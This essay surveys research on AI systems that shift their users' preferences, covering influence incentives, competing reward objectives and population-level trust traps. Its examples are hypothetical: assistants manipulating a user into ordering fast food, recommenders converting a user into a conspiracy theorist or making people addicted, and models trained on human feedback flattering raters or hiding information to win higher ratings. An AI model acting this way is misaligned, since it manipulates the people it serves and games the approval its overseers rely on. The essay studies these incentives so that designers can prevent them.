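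An AI system can change its user's preferences without anyone intending it to. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. So it reassures her and orders the food, and she ends up satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request might have been horrified.

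Her assistant has an influence incentive, because it scores best on its objective by changing the preferences used to compute its score. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had always done nothing. This definition also covers changes that are only side effects.

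### A model with changing preferences

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a single reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues extend it to what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- a set of states, which describe the person's outward situation;
- a set of cognitive states, which cover everything in the person that affects how they judge things, including preferences, beliefs and moods;
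- a set of actions the system can take;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state and cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action;
- a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state, which score every possible step.

Each reward function scores all the steps, including those taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. A sober man can have a view about what a barman should do when he is drunk, and the drunk man can have a different one. The model therefore contains several scores for the same step, and the designer has to choose which to add up. Two natural choices are

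real-time score = R(step 1, preferences at step 1) + R(step 2, preferences at step 2) + …

initial score = R(step 1, preferences at step 1) + R(step 2, preferences at step 1) + …

where R is the reward for a step according to the preferences named.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal as soon as the system stops showing them.

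| | System does nothing | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Score by Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| Score by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the real-time score. The first showing scores −100 because the original Bob is still the judge, and each later showing scores 100 because the new Bob is. Over two steps, influencing him scores −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, influencing him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. So for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is always to influence him.

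Carroll and colleagues argue that a penalty larger than −100 would not permanently remove the incentive. If Bob would hate to spend years as a conspiracy theorist, he could score the first showing at −10,000, which would remove the incentive for a while. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to restore it, the original Bob could respond, and so on without end. The real-time score also depends on the assumption that 100 from one Bob means as much as 100 from the other. Pettigrew faced the same difficulty in comparing earlier and later selves.

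Another of their examples shows how much depends on that assumption. A person initially scores a system's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0, and once influenced scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers inaction under both sets of preferences. Over ten steps, a system that never influences the person collects 50, while one that influences them at every step except the last collects 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The real-time score is therefore higher with influence that the person opposes both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect a judgement on which all the person's preferences agree, though one could argue that the person is happier in the influenced state.

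### Scoring by the preferences a person starts with

A designer might try to remove the incentive by scoring every outcome by the user's initial preferences. The system then gains nothing by making the user easier to please, and it leaves the original Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, its highest-scoring policy is to keep him one. If he recovered, the system would convert him back, because it would still be scoring outcomes by his initial preferences.

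This effect, called lock-in, could also occur with a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the start of treatment, when he still approves of his unhealthy thinking, and then encourages that thinking. Asking him again every few months may not help, because if the chatbot has kept his preferences from changing, he will probably give the same answers.

A system that serves people's initial preferences can also change those people in ways they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man, Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life and scores each further step at −10. Suppose each step is a month, and he would have scored each month of poetry at 5 before he became a poet. A year as a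 poet is then worth 60 by his initial preferences and −120 by his later ones. A system that maximises the initial score will keep encouraging him to write.

The real-time score would have left Derek alone but ruins Bob, while the initial score ruins Derek and protects Bob only if the system starts interacting with him early enough.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob's case suggests that a system's incentive to influence a person's preferences grows the further ahead it plans. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases, in which the person has two possible sets of preferences, the system can bring about the second only by a particular act of influence, no outcomes are random, and the change is permanent. If the system could earn a higher long-run average real-time reward after the change than it ever could without it, then for every sufficiently long planning horizon,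 all the best policies include the act of influence.

The reason is that the cost of changing someone occurs once and the gain keeps accumulating. If converting a user costs 1,000 and afterwards earns 1 more per day than leaving her alone, a system that plans for two years won't do it and one that plans for three years will. (Bob's case falls outside the theorem, because he recovers when left alone, but the arithmetic is similar.)

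Short horizons prevent some of this. A system can't learn a plan that takes 50 steps if its training only covers 10. But some influence is rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow, so a system trained only to get the next click will choose it, while one trained on a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But the same change could let a recommender learn to increase its reward by making people addicted.

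The incentive to influence preferences can appear and then disappear as the horizon lengthens. Carroll and colleagues work out a case in which influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. A developer who tested that system only at horizons of 5 and 20 steps would miss the incentive.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. Suppose a site picks each video by predicting how long the user will stay that evening, and regularly retrains the predictor on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole evening, even though the program only ever chooses the next video.

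### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and match most of them to existing methods. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer.

| Objective | Whose preferences score the outcome | What goes wrong | Practice it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | The system may convert people to preferences that score higher | Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement |
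| Final | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so almost any influence can pay | Human feedback on finished answers |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Lock-in, or a life the person comes to hate | Learning a user's preferences once, then training on long simulated conversations |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and still pushes Derek into poetry | Some research proposals for recommenders |
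| Constrained real-time | The person's at each step, with any influence on preferences forbidden | The system can often do little or nothing | None; proposed by Carroll and colleagues |
| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Clickbait, and less capable systems | Most recommenders in use; human feedback on one answer at a time |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person | Attempts to correct for biases or work out what people would ideally want |
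| Unanimous | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction | None; proposed by Carroll and colleagues |

Human feedback appears twice because the match depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the rater judges the answer after reading all of it, using whatever opinion she has formed from it. The model can then earn a higher rating by flattering her, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If each answer is a step, training optimizes only one step ahead.

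These matches are rough, partly because they assume that the system can tell what cognitive state a person is in and that people in the same state change in the same ways. In practice, developers pool ratings from many people at many moments. Carroll and colleagues think the result is closer to a privileged set of preferences that no actual person holds, and that it is unlikely to strike the right balance by accident.

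Carroll and colleagues also argue that no formula can choose the right objective from the scores alone. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. They give her exactly the same scores as Bob. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but any rule that looks only at the scores must treat the two alike. A fuller description could include whatever makes the cases different, such as the falsity of the conspiracy theories, but a designer would then have to decide in advance which differences matter for every kind of influence a general-purpose assistant might have.

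Better information about users wouldn't remove the problem, since the system in the model already has complete information about a person's possible preferences and how they change.

### Requiring every set of preferences to approve

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow good influence without deciding which preferences are right. A policy is acceptable only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could reach. The system must then choose an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy beats by scoring higher under at least one set of preferences and no lower under any other. The approach extends Pettigrew's suggestion that people should approve of a nudge both before and after it.

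It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would each prefer their own career, but all the possible Taylors agree that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

In most of the other examples, the rule recommends doing nothing. Inaction always passes the test because the test compares each policy with inaction. A single possible self can veto any other policy. The original Bob rightly vetoes the conspiracy theories, but the tired Diana also vetoes the personal trainer. A tutor that gave a bored pupil a love of mathematics could also fail the test if the bored pupil objected.

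The rule may also become stricter as systems become more capable. A set of preferences is reachable if some policy could bring it about, so a more persuasive system can reach more sets, including strange ones, and any one of them can rule out a policy. A system able to turn someone into a fanatic would have to satisfy the fanatic's preferences, even if creating a fanatic was never its aim.

Doing nothing is not always clearly defined, either. A news site has to show something on its front page. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A council that rejects a tram line faces the same difficulty.

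### Standards for a good assistant

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences are the wrong target for alignment. They accept that a system can handle derived preference changes by aiming at what a person would want if she were better informed. They don't think this helps when her values themselves change, because the new values may be no better informed than the old ones. Averaging over past, present and future selves, as Pettigrew does, still requires a way to weight them.

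Tan and colleagues propose that a system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its role. A good general-purpose assistant, for example, doesn't pretend to know which of two hard choices is better, helps people decide for themselves, and lets their values grow without manipulating them. They want the people affected to negotiate and agree on the standards. They argue that developers already work somewhat like this, since developers usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether the rater personally wants it.

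Under this proposal, the assistant isn't trying to maximise Alice's satisfaction, so it has no reason to soothe her worries just to raise its score. Tan and colleagues also discuss a related incentive that arises when a system adds up its rewards across different requests. If it earns 9 for giving a student the answer to a problem and 6 for teaching her how to solve it, it can increase its total by persuading her to ask for answers. They suggest building systems that rank outcomes within each kind of request but have no preference between one kind and another, so that such persuasion gains them nothing. They concede that nobody yet knows how to do this at scale.

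The standards are less helpful for deciding what to do when Alice asks for fast food. A good assistant puts her values ahead of her passing requests, which suggests refusing, but it also lets her values change, which suggests ordering the food if she has changed her mind. Tan and colleagues want it to support only "normatively acceptable" kinds of change, but none of the eight objectives settles which kinds those are. Human assistants manage reasonably well without a theory, which Carroll and colleagues find somewhat encouraging.

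Training may also bring back the old incentive. If developers teach the standards by having people rate the assistant's answers, the assistant is again rewarded for approval and can gain by impressing the raters instead of meeting the standards. A good description of the role doesn't remove that incentive, so developers would need a way to check the assistant's conduct that it can't influence by being persuasive.

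### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran object that, in practice, Carroll and colleagues' unanimous rule would often mean the AI should do nothing. They think influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, and want designers to control its direction. Their model separates beliefs from preferences and divides preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, a person's sense of who she is, and general values. It also separates what the AI does from the design of the interaction, such as how a screen presents the options, to tell how much each contributes to a change.

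The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole period, as best it can estimate it, while respecting limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between the layers:

conflict in week 1 + conflict in week 2 + … ≤ the permitted total

Later weeks may count for less. Kanwal and Tran suggest several ways to measure conflict, such as comparing how the layers would rank the same actions.

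However, people can become more coherent by giving something up. Suppose the conflict between Alice's cravings and her concern for her health measures 0.5 a week, and the permitted total for a year is 10. If an assistant helps her eat well until the cravings fade after 30 weeks, the total is 15, which is over the limit. If it instead talks her out of caring about her health in four weeks, the total is 2, which is within the limit.

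Another limit, called reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back with her final preferences, not reject what happened. This guards against changes that people regret, such as Derek's career. But like the final objective in the table, it gives authority to the final self, and the converted Bob would happily endorse his conversion.

Kanwal and Tran also want preferences to develop from sound beliefs and within limits on manipulation. Requiring sound beliefs would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false. It would do less for Alice, who may already know what fast food does to her. Her protection depends almost entirely on the limit on manipulation, and someone has to decide where reassurance ends and manipulation begins. Kanwal and Tran's framework gives designers an explicit place to make that decision, which is better than hiding it in a reward function.

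### A population of users

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when everyone has a personal assistant. Each user has values V, the assistant has a model M of those values, and E stands for the values that would best suit current conditions. In the simplest version, with one user,

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

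where α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its model of her, w is how quickly she learns from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind them by

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With w = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and v = 0.002, a user whose assistant has no pull lags by 0.04. The lag doubles to 0.08 if α is 0.1 and reaches 0.24 if α is 0.5. But the gap between the user and her assistant is v/λ = 0.02 for any α. The assistant seems to understand her almost perfectly, and with the paper's standard settings she uses it 99.8 per cent of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

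Institutions may also adapt to what people value. If they do, the assistants slow change across the whole society, because people lag behind conditions that themselves lag behind people's values. Suppose institutions respond to people's values as quickly as people learn, and the other numbers stay the same. Without any pull from the assistants, society changes at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With α at 0.1, it changes at a third of that speed.

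Tomašev and colleagues prove that when conditions change steadily, a stronger constant pull always makes the combined performance of user and assistant worse. This follows almost directly from their assumptions, since the assistant in the model can only pull people towards what they used to value. A real assistant might also help them understand what is changing. If this help doubled w to 0.1, the lag with α at 0.1 would fall back to 0.04, the same as with no pull.

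The model also assumes that people's values ought to match E, at least for practical success. If a society is becoming crueller, a user whose values lag behind may be better for it, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. Their proposed remedy has the same problem. The assistant would loosen its pull and update its model of the user faster when the user's values are far from E, so it would have to know which values suit the times. Updating faster at all times would avoid this requirement, but they warn that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth.

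Another of their theorems shows that if social influence is very strong compared with learning from experience, everyone's values converge on the average of what would suit each person. Two communities whose best values are +1 and −1 both end up at 0, which suits neither. Assistants don't affect this result, because in unchanging conditions their models catch up with their users and the assistants' pull on users' values disappears. But in an extension of the model, values that a developer builds into every assistant reduce the differences between communities, even when social influence is weak.

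### Changed beliefs and changed wants

These models show when a system would gain by changing what people want, but not how much real systems do so. Tomašev and colleagues cite three experiments on AI influence. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans in debate 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic information about its opponents. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months.

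Tomašev and colleagues describe only the last of the three results as lasting, and it concerns beliefs. Someone who stops believing that a vaccine is a plot may decide to have it, but she may have wanted to stay healthy all along. Views on policy are harder to classify, since a person can change her mind about a tax because she has learned what it does or because she cares more about equality. Neither the writing experiment nor the debating experiment shows which of these happened, or whether the change outlasted the experiment.

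Carroll and colleagues' model doesn't separate the two either, because a cognitive state includes beliefs. They agree that a change of belief ideally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but doubt that current methods of learning people's preferences can distinguish the two kinds of change. Even Bob's wants may stay the same throughout. If he has always wanted to know the truth and the system has misled him about where to find it, then only his derived preferences have changed. In that case, a designer could object to the change as deception without deciding which of his preferences should count.

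The experiment with free supplies of a new drink could be adapted to test for lasting changes in what people want. Researchers would randomly assign people different assistants, or none, for several months and question them repeatedly to account for day-to-day shifts like those in the kidney study *Moral Change or Noise?*. If groups that knew the same facts about diet still differed in how much they cared about their health half a year after the assistants were withdrawn, the assistants would probably have changed people's preferences and not just their beliefs.
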